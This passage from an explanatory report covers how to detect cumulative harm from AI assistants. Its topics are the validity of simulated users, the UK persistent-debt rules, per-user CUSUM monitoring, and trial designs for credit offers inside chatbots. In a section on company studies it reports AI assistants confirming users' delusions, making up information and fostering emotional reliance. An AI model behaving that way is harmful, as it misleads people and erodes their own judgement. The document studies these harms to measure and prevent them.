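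These simulated users' messages are fixed in advance, so the users deteriorate at the same rate however well the assistant responds, and the simulation can't show what difference the assistant made. The judge also saw each message and reply without the earlier conversation, so, like a single-response test, it couldn't detect harm that builds up across messages.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

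*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates two ways a simulation can go wrong. The simulated users may not behave like people, or the automatic scores may not match people's experience. Shen and colleagues checked their scoring by having three experts rescore 100 episodes, and the judge model's agreement with them was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Experts also helped choose which model should play each age group, but the researchers didn't compare the simulated users with real ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a co-author with a background in psychology check a sample of scenarios for plausibility and left validation by clinicians to future work.

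Researchers who have compared simulated users with real ones have found clear differences. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared real users in 1,000 chatbot conversations with seven simulators given the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, told only to act as a human user, wrote 659. The simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and gave much more praise. A simulated payday borrower might explain that this is her tenth advance and that her rent has gone up, while a real one types "need $45 til friday". The assistant would probably give the simulated borrower better advice, so the test would make the assistant look safer than it is.

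Simulated users also make different decisions from real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A simulator with this fault could misestimate how often the borrower accepts an advance.

To measure an assistant's effect, a simulator mainly has to reproduce how users' behaviour changes when the assistant changes. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with real conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Two Claude simulators came close to the real difference between the two cases,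 but pushed back at least twice as often as real users in each. An evaluator could correct for a simulator that always pushes back too often, but not for one that responds the same way however the assistant behaves.

Changing the assistant in a simulated experiment can also change the simulated user. If the prompt describes a warm companion, the model may simulate a lonelier person than it would if the prompt described a businesslike assistant, and the warm companion will then appear to cause loneliness. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found shifts of this kind and recommends treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default. Researchers can detect the problem by checking a trait that the assistant can't affect, such as where the user grew up. If that trait differs between the two versions, the simulated users were different from the start. Specifying the relevant facts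 about each user in advance reduces these shifts.

The evidence is more encouraging for simpler uses. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants, and *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) puts the correlation with human ratings at about 0.7 for its profile-based simulators. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites tests on retail tasks in which an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Those tests come from *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also found that simulated users were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

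### Checking a simulator against months of real use

All of these comparisons concern single conversations or short tasks. Checking a simulation of long-term use requires records of people over a similar period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI. About a year later, it reached 439 of them again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Shen and colleagues' simulated users come back every day for 30 days, so a simulation like theirs couldn't show people quitting. The survey is an imperfect standard because nearly two-thirds of the original users were missing from the follow-up, and it can't show what the companions caused.

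For debt, researchers could combine the two methods by having a model play the borrower and using ordinary arithmetic to track her balance and fees. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general simulator along these lines, which links people's changing goals and interests to the immediate and delayed results of their actions.

A demanding test would give such a simulator the starting finances of the UK payday loan applicants and check whether the simulated applicants who got loans began missing payments in the second half of the year. But the published results might be in the model's training data, so a trial with unreleased results would be a better test.

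## Can usage records flag harm while it builds up?

UK credit card companies must check at least once a month whether each customer is in persistent debt, which they cannot detect from any single payment. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, introduced the rule in 2018. Under *CONC 6.7 Post contract*, a section of the FCA's rulebook, it applies when a customer has paid "a lower amount in principal than in interest, fees and charges" over the previous 18 months. Principal is the money borrowed on the card, not including interest added later. The rule excludes accounts whose balance fell below £200 at any point in that period.

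Suppose someone owes £2,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month, stops using the card and pays only the usual minimum (interest plus 1% of the balance). The first payment is £60, of which £40 is interest. After 18 months of on-time minimum payments, they have paid about £662 in interest and £331 of the debt. The FCA doesn't treat paying the minimum by itself as a sign of financial difficulty. But anyone who pays only this minimum on a card that charges more than 1% a month will eventually meet the definition.

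The lender then has to act in stages.

1. **At 18 months**, it tells the customer about the problem, explains that paying more would cut the cost, warns that it may later suspend the card, and gives contact details for not-for-profit debt advisers.
2. **Nine to ten months later**, it looks at the customer's payments since the first warning. If they point to a second 18 months of persistent debt, it repeats the warning.
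3. **At 36 months**, it offers ways to clear the balance faster, usually within three to four years. It must suspend or cancel the card if the customer doesn't reply, or can afford to pay more but refuses. If the customer can't afford any of the options, the lender has to make allowances, such as reducing or waiving interest.

The FCA's *Helping customers in persistent debt* estimated that more than 3 million cardholders met the definition of persistent debt. On average, they paid about £2.50 in interest and charges for every £1 of debt they repaid.

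### Did the warnings help?

The share of card accounts in persistent debt fell from 7% in 2018 to 3% by early 2023, according to EconoTimes' *UK Persistent-Debt Rates Rise Again After Falling to 3%, FCA Says*, which reports on the FCA's 2026 evaluation. Of the customers who got a first letter, 53% had left persistent debt within 18 months. Some would have done so without a letter, but the figures don't show how many. The FCA couldn't determine how much the rules had contributed, partly because the pandemic, higher living costs and rising interest rates affected people's debts over the same years. Preliminary data suggest the share is rising again.

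The debt charity StepChange thinks the warning comes too late and wants lenders to step in properly at 18 months instead of 36. Its *Credit cards, financial difficulty and persistent debt* (2026) reports a survey in which 8 in 10 people in persistent card debt found it hard to keep up with bills and credit payments, compared with 4 in 10 UK adults.

Warnings can also do damage. In 2022, the debt charity StepChange surveyed clients whose lenders had contacted them about persistent debt. Only 7% felt the contact had improved their situation, while 36% felt it had made things worse. Some had taken out more credit because they were asked to make higher payments. People who go to a debt charity are already in trouble, so the share who were worse off is probably lower among all borrowers who were contacted.

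The rule is easy to apply, whatever its effects, because it compares two sums over a fixed period and lenders already have both in their records.

### What AI companies count

AI companies have mostly published measurements of conversations. The largest study of possible harm, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), was done at Anthropic and analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025.

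The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

| Type of potential | A severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a user's delusion or makes up information |
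| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

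Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grade of "mild" counts as agreeing with a human rating of "moderate".

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Around one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

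Some transcripts also contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

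Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different set of conversations, which users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, and the rise may partly reflect a change in who sends feedback. Conversations with this potential also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so low ratings would be a poor way for a company to find them.

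OpenAI defines emotional reliance as patterns such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships or obligations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot.

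It also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. The replies met its standards 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. This score measures the assistant's behaviour and doesn't show whether users became less reliant.

### One in 1,300 conversations, but how many people?

A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 100 conversations a year with Claude. If severe reality distortion were equally likely in each one, about 7% of users would experience it at least once in the year. If it instead happened in every conversation for some users and never for the rest, fewer than one user in 1,000 would be affected. The published rate fits both patterns, but the second is much more worrying for cumulative harm. Similarly, OpenAI's weekly figure could describe the same 1.2 million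 people all year or a different 1.2 million each week.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single transcripts. They expect repeated disempowerment to compound, but their method can't detect this. It would probably rate the payday borrower's question about a $45 shortfall as "none" or "mild" for action distortion on each of the 26 paydays. None of the 26 transcripts would show what she paid in fees.

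### A running total for each user

A company could instead compare each user with their own past. One standard way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 as a method of industrial inspection. It adds up small deviations from a person's usual level and raises an alarm when the total gets large enough:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k), with an alarm when S(t) ≥ h.

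Here x(t) is the latest measurement, m is the user's usual level, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and h is the alarm level. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a few good months don't hide a later decline.

Suppose a user has linked a bank account, and the monitor adds up the overdraft, late-payment and cash-advance fees for each two-week pay period. Before using the assistant, the user paid an average of $4 per period. The company sets k at $1 and h at $10, so a period adds to the running total only if its fees exceed $5.

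| Pay period | Fees | Fees minus $5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $3 | −$2 | $0 |
| 3 | $6 | $1 | $1 |
| 4 | $7 | $2 | $3 |
| 5 | $6 | $1 | $4 |
| 6 | $8 | $3 | $7 |
| 7 | $7 | $2 | $9 |
| 8 | $8 | $3 | $12 (alarm) |

Fees never went above $8 in a period, so an alarm set at $10 per period would not have gone off. Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. With h at $20 and fees staying at $8, the cumulative alarm would have come three periods later.

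The method depends on a baseline from before the harm began. The payday borrower pays an average of about $6.75 in fees per payday from her first advance onwards. If the monitor treated that as her usual level, it would probably never raise an alarm. A company that kept updating the baseline would have a similar problem, because the baseline would shift along with a slow decline. Linked accounts can supply older transactions for debt, but the company would usually have no record of how lonely or skilled the user was before.

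Choosing what to measure is also harder outside finance. A company could have a model estimate loneliness from someone's messages, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that apply in particular contexts. If the estimates were biased in the same direction every week, the bias would accumulate in a running total.

Like any before-and-after comparison, an alarm can't show that the assistant caused the change; only a trial could. The user in the table may have changed because they lost a job or had a baby.

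### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a company sets h so high that a user whom the assistant isn't harming sets off an alarm only once in 500 pay periods, or about 19 years. About 5% of these users will still set one off each year. Suppose also that the assistant is harming 1% of its million users, and that the monitor catches 80% of them within the year.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
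| Harmed by the assistant | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not harmed by it | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor flags 57,500 people, and only 8,000 of them, about 14%, are being harmed. This is the base-rate problem: when a condition is rare, even a small error rate among the many people without it produces more flags than the condition itself does. In general, if p is the share harmed, s the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

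share of flags that are correct = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be correct. Another option is to monitor only people at higher risk. In a group where the assistant is harming 10% of users, 64% of the flags would be correct.

A second test with the same accuracy would also help. If the company applied it to the 57,500 people, 6,400 of the harmed users and 2,475 of the others would fail both tests, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 3,600 of the 10,000 harmed users, up from 2,000 with one test. The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Someone with a new baby might fail both because their fees rose and they were awake and chatting at three in the morning.

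In practice the company wouldn't know any of these figures. To measure how many harmed users a monitor detects, the company would first have to know which users were harmed. Even a randomised trial can only put bounds on the share of users harmed.

The flags are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose the company randomly assigns users to versions, and the monitor flags 5.75% of users on the first version and 6.5% on the second. If the monitor is equally accurate for both, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the difference implies that the first version harms 1% of its users and the second harms 2%. The company could learn this without determining which individuals were harmed.

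### What should happen after a flag?

Any response to these flags would reach about six unharmed people for every harmed one, so it has to be something the unharmed people wouldn't mind much. Locking 57,500 people out of their assistant would be hard to justify. Showing them what they've paid in fees this year seems reasonable, since a printed total reduced payday borrowing in Bertrand and Morse's experiment. The assistant could also mention paying in instalments the next time the user asks for an advance.

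The persistent-debt rule has a sensible structure for this, because the response gets stronger only as the evidence builds up. A first flag leads to a letter, and a lender doesn't suspend the card until the problem has lasted three years. At that point, the FCA generally expects lenders to suspend the cards of customers who can't afford the repayment options, unless losing the card would seriously hurt someone who relies on it for essentials such as food. An assistant can be essential too, for instance to a housebound person who has few other people to talk to.

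But StepChange's survey is a reason to test even a mild message before sending it to everyone. A user who reads that the company has noticed "signs of dependence" might feel ashamed or spied on, and a user who is told to borrow less might have no other way to buy food. Messages are also easy to ignore. MoneyAge's *FCA urges credit card firms to review approach to debt customers* reports that the regulator was concerned that people in long-term persistent debt might not be answering lenders' letters, and that it advised lenders to discuss repayment with them directly. A company could send its message to a random half of the flagged users and check whether they later pay less in fees than the rest.

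### The cost to privacy

Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, which groups similar conversations and has a model summarise each group, so that researchers see patterns instead of individual chats. Per-user monitoring, by contrast, requires the company to link a person's conversations over many months and, to detect debt, to have their bank records too. Mitchell and colleagues raise privacy and surveillance concerns even about trials whose participants know that researchers are logging their conversations, and most users of an assistant haven't agreed to anything like that.

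CUSUM can reduce the amount of data a company keeps. Updating the total requires only the previous total, the settings and the latest measurement, so the company could delete the rest or do the calculation on the user's phone. A data breach would then expose less, but the user or a reviewer would have a harder time finding out why an alarm went off. Even a single number is sensitive if it tracks whether someone is falling into debt, because a company that sells cash advances could use it to find customers as well as people who need help.

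Asking for consent is the obvious safeguard, though it weakens the monitoring. People who agree may be more careful with money than those who refuse, and someone hiding a debt from their family may be particularly unlikely to sign up. Consent still seems worth requiring when most flags are wrong. The company can estimate how common problems are from a smaller group of volunteers, as long as it doesn't assume they represent everyone.

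### Harm "accumulated over time" in EU law

The EU's AI Act (2024) recognises cumulative harm. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to Recital 29, which explains these bans, the harms include "harms that may be accumulated over time". The bans have applied since February 2025.

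A company can break these rules without intending harm. However long the harm has been building up, a regulator also has to show that the system used a banned technique or exploited a vulnerability, and that this materially distorted what people did. An assistant that gives the payday borrower the same reasonable-sounding answer 26 times probably does neither. The case would be stronger if a company had designed its assistant to offer advances when users were most desperate.

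A recital guides how courts read a law but doesn't create obligations of its own. Neither Recital 29 nor Article 5 sets a period for adding up the harm or a baseline for comparison, so a regulator would have to argue for both in each case. The FCA avoided that argument by specifying an 18-month period and a comparison of two sums in its rule.

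## How would one test an AI assistant for cumulative debt?

To test whether showing people credit offers leaves them worse off, a developer could randomly give half of a group of users an assistant that may present offers for cards, loans and cash advances, and give the other half the same assistant without offers. When the payday borrower says she is $45 short, the first version might show her an advance. The second would still answer her question and could explain what an advance is, but it wouldn't offer her one.

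The first version is close to existing products. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reports that, like Experian, the store-card company Synchrony and the payments company Klarna are moving their products into ChatGPT. Synchrony wants shoppers to be able to pay with its cards without leaving the conversation.

The two versions should match in every other way, including how often they suggest asking about instalments.

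### Households, consent and credit files

The developer could randomise sessions, people or households. If it randomised sessions, the payday borrower would see offers on about 13 of her 26 paydays, and nobody could tell which version had caused her debt in December. Randomising people avoids this, but couples often share bills, so one partner's loan can affect the other's bank balance. Randomising households is safest, because everyone at an address gets the same version.

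Randomizing by household requires a larger trial, because people who live together tend to have similar finances and so add less information than strangers would. With m participants per household and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. If every household contributed two people and the correlation was 0.3, that would be 30% more. Most households would probably contribute only one person, so the increase would be smaller.

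Researchers should ask for consent before anyone knows which version each participant will get, so that both arms have the same kinds of people. They need separate permissions to use the assistant's records and to obtain credit files. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets participants revise their permissions during the study.

A developer may already have some of the credit data, since ChatGPT users can connect their Experian reports. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, these reports update monthly, but OpenAI deletes the data within 30 days if a user disconnects Experian. People whose debts are growing may be the most likely to disconnect. Some lenders also report to only one or two of the three big US bureaus, according to the same help page. The trial should therefore ask participants for separate permission to collect their credit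 data from all three bureaus for 18 months, even if they stop using the assistant.

### What to measure, and when

The primary outcome is whether a person has any non-mortgage debt in default 12 months after the trial starts. Researchers must choose this outcome in advance so that they don't pick out a chance result afterwards. Default is a better measure than total debt because borrowing more can leave someone better off, while defaulting seldom does.

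It has two weaknesses. People who see offers may open more accounts, which gives them more debts to default on. And the payday borrower might never default at all. She repays every advance, so she could pay $176 in fees and still count as a success. The secondary outcomes should cover these gaps, and they should include all of a person's lenders:

- default on debts that the person already had when the trial began
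- missed payments, new credit applications and total non-mortgage debt
- fees and interest in linked bank accounts, including fees for advances that never appear in a credit file
- progress towards the financial goals that the person wrote down at the start.

| Month | What the measurement can show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether people took the offers and applied for other credit |
| 3 | Early relief, which in the UK payday study had ended by about this point |
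| 6 | Missed payments, and the first new defaults |
| 12 | The primary outcome |
| 18 | Defaults on debts that people stopped paying late in the first year |

The last measurement matters because UK bureaus record a default only after a six-month delay. If someone first misses a payment in month 8, the debt can't be in default until month 14. Effects can also keep growing. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment by the music service Pandora in which the effects of showing more advertisements could be over twice as large after a year as after two months.

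The researchers should also name the subgroups beforehand. These could include people whose bank balance had fallen to about zero in the previous 90 days, people with revolving debt, and people who had taken several advances in the past six months. The researchers should define these subgroups from records made before the trial, since the offers could change who is short of cash later.

### If the company won't withhold the feature

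Even if a company wants to release credit offers to everyone at once, researchers can create a comparison in three ways, each relying on a different assumption.

In a **long-term holdout**, the company releases the feature to everyone except a small random group. The method depends on the offers being the only difference between that group and other users. Companies often keep adding improvements to the main version only, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all those changes. The holdout also has to begin on the day of release, because taking offers away later may not undo debts that people already have.

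Large holdouts are possible. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a long experiment involving about 1.3 million users of the search function in the Chinese app WeChat. Because such experiments are expensive, this was one of only two long tests of individual changes that WeChat Search ran in that period. Facebook has run a holdout on notifications for more than a year. But *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies leave most holdouts running for a long time and end them without learning anything, and it recommends them only when the purpose is clear.

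**A staggered release** gives the feature to randomly chosen groups on different dates, and compares those who have it with those still waiting. This assumes that waiting doesn't change what people do. Someone who knows offers will arrive in March might put off borrowing in February. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the feature. If that happened after six months, the 12-month results would compare people who had seen offers for a year with people who had seen them for six months. To measure default properly, the last group would have to wait at least 12 months.

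**Random encouragement** lets everyone use the feature but prompts only some users to try it. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) gives the example of recommending extra friends to some Facebook users to learn whether having more friends makes people more active. As in the UK payday study, dividing the groups' difference in outcome by their difference in use gives the effect of using the feature.

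Suppose 50% of the encouraged users try the feature and 20% of the others do. If 5.15% of the encouraged users end up in default and 5% of the others do, then using the feature raises the default rate by an estimated 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or half a percentage point.

This works only if the encouragement affects debt solely by changing how much people use the feature, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. A message reading "See how much you could borrow" might violate this assumption by sending people to a payday lender. A $20 reward for trying the feature would violate it too, since $20 is nearly half of what the payday borrower needs. The method also assumes that the prompts don't annoy anyone into using the feature less.

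Even then, *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) notes that such designs usually identify only a local effect, meaning the effect on people whose use the encouragement changed. The payday borrower would probably look for an advance without any prompting, so the estimate would not cover her. Encouragement is therefore the weakest of the three designs for this question, and a holdout is the best.

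### How many people would it take?

The researchers first choose two probabilities. They accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (the power). For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as total debt, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per arm.

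If encouragement raises use by only 30 percentage points, the average difference between the arms shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 standard deviations. Because the formula squares d, the trial then needs about 11 times as many people.

For an outcome that people either have or don't, such as a default, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²,

where p0 is the share in default without offers and p1 the share with them.

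| Effect to detect | Offers assigned at random | Encouragement that raises use by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 per arm | 17,400 per arm |
| Default rises from 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 per arm | 336,000 per arm |

An increase of half a percentage point in the default rate is a small but realistic effect to look for. It would occur if the offers led 5% of users to borrow and a tenth of those defaulted as a result. Among 10 million users, that would put 50,000 more people in default. A trial with 625 participants, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, would have about a 6% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

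A university team would struggle to recruit 62,400 people. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants, and at that rate the team would have to screen nearly 790,000. OpenAI would need to enroll about one in 3,200 of the people who ask ChatGPT about money each month.

In a holdout, fewer people have to go without the feature. If ten participants have the offers for every one who doesn't, the holdout group needs only about 16,500 people, but the researchers would need credit files for more than 180,000 participants in total.

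*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample, which would be nearly 125,000 people per arm here. The trial could be smaller if it recruited only people who are short of cash. If 15% of them would default anyway and offers raised that to 16.5%, it would need about 9,300 people per arm. It wouldn't measure the effect on better-off users, but they are less likely to be harmed.

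The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required sample size from 31,200 to about 53,000. They allow a looser standard for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so 5% seems defensible.

### Four threats to the result

**People drop out.** With 31,200 people in each arm, the difference between 5% and 5.5% is only 156 people. If 156 more defaulters left the arm with offers than the other arm, the effect would nearly disappear. Credit files solve most of this problem, because the bureau can still report on people who stop using the app. The researchers should then use an intention-to-treat comparison, as in the South African loan trial. Some people will still withdraw permission for their credit files. The guidelines suggest treating a gap in dropout between the arms as a possible sign of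 harm.

**People use rival assistants.** Participants who aren't shown offers can get them from another app. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI sites for two weeks, but few people would accept that for 18 months. If everyone in one arm saw offers and 30% of the other arm saw similar ones elsewhere, the measured effect would shrink by 30% and the trial would need about twice as many people. Measuring the use of other apps is better than trying to prevent it. Bank records show advances from any app, and credit files show applications to any lender that checks them. The diluted figure is still the right one for a developer deciding whether to release the feature, since its users will also have access to rivals.

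**The model changes.** The guidelines recommend "pinning" the model, which means keeping the same version throughout. That suits a trial lasting a few weeks, but after 18 months a pinned assistant would be badly out of date, and its users would have missed every safety fix. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), lists version-tracking infrastructure among the emerging solutions.

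The developer could instead update both arms on the same day and record each change. If v1, v2 and so on are the successive versions, the trial compares

Y(offers with v1, offers with v2, …) with Y(v1, v2, …),

where Y is the person's outcome after using that sequence. The result is the effect of having offers in an assistant that keeps improving, which is what users experience. It can't show which version did the harm. Enrolling a new group of participants every few months would help, because each group would meet a different version first.

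**Users influence one another.** Someone who gets a good offer may send the link to a colleague in the other arm, or borrow to lend money to a friend. Shared links would usually make the difference between the arms look too small. The developer can prevent some of this by assigning everyone in a household the same version and making offer links work only for the person who received them.

Assigning whole towns would prevent more spillover between people, but with 100 participants per town and a correlation of just 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need about twice as many people. Spillover also affects encouragement designs, since a prompt sent to one person may lead a friend to try the feature. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) shows that effects among connected people are harder to define and estimate unless each person responds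 only to their own encouragement.

### When should the trial stop?

Suppose that after six months, 10.6% of the people shown offers have missed a payment, compared with 10% of those not shown them. If the researchers continue the trial, they may be harming people who agreed to take part before anyone had seen these results. If they stop and the difference was due to chance, they still won't know whether the offers cause missed payments, and companies may keep showing them to millions of other people.

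Stopping the offers doesn't require stopping the measurements, which removes much of the dilemma. The researchers could adopt a rule like this one before the trial begins:

1. A committee independent of the company compares missed payments in the two arms at months 1, 3 and 6.
2. If the arm with offers is worse by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time, the company switches the offers off.
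3. The bureaus keep supplying credit files until month 18, and the researchers offer free debt advice to participants in both arms.
4. The committee never ends the trial early because the offers seem to be helping.

With 31,200 people per arm and a 10% rate of missed payments, researchers would withdraw the offers once the gap in that rate between arms reached about 0.6 percentage points. Three checks at the 1% significance level give at most a 3% chance of stopping because of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level would raise that chance to about 14%.

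The rule uses missed payments because waiting for defaults would be too late to protect anyone. It treats good and bad results differently because UK payday borrowers also looked better off for the first two or three months. If the primary outcome shows harm at month 12, the offers should end then too, leaving the last six months for follow-up only.

A holdout is easier to defend ethically than a trial that introduces the offers, because everyone who sees the offers would have seen them anyway. But if the results show harm, the company would have to switch off the offers for participants and also consider everyone else who has them.

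### Who could run it?

The AI company holds the usage records and controls who sees offers, while credit bureaus hold the credit files. OpenAI could run a version of the trial alone, using people who have already connected their Experian reports. But those people chose to connect, probably because they monitor their credit, and they agreed to a finance feature, not to an experiment on their debts. OpenAI would also be judging a product it has a stake in.

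The UK payday study is a precedent for combining records that different organisations hold. The credit bureau that the FCA commissioned matched borrowers to their files by name, address and date of birth. Two of the three researchers worked for the regulator at the time, and Gathergood, an academic, advised it. A trial of an assistant could work in a similar way:

1. Participants give their name, address and date of birth when they consent, since an AI company may have little more than an email address.
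2. The company sends the bureaus these details and each person's arm, but no conversations.
3. The bureaus add the credit outcomes, remove the names and send the file to independent researchers.
4. The researchers publish the result, whatever it is, following a plan they registered before the trial.

The company would never see the credit files, and the bureaus would never see the chats. Experian also has an interest in the result because it sells credit offers inside ChatGPT. That is another reason to use several bureaus and have someone else do the analysis.

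The UK could be a practical place to try this. PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Experian's customers there can now see their credit scores in ChatGPT, and the FCA has matched records on this scale before. But the FCA regulates lenders and may not have the same power to demand records from an AI company. It also promised the payday lenders anonymity, so the researchers couldn't publish how many applications each lending process had handled. In a trial of a well-known assistant, the company's identity would be hard to hide, so a company that expected a bad result would have little reason to volunteer.
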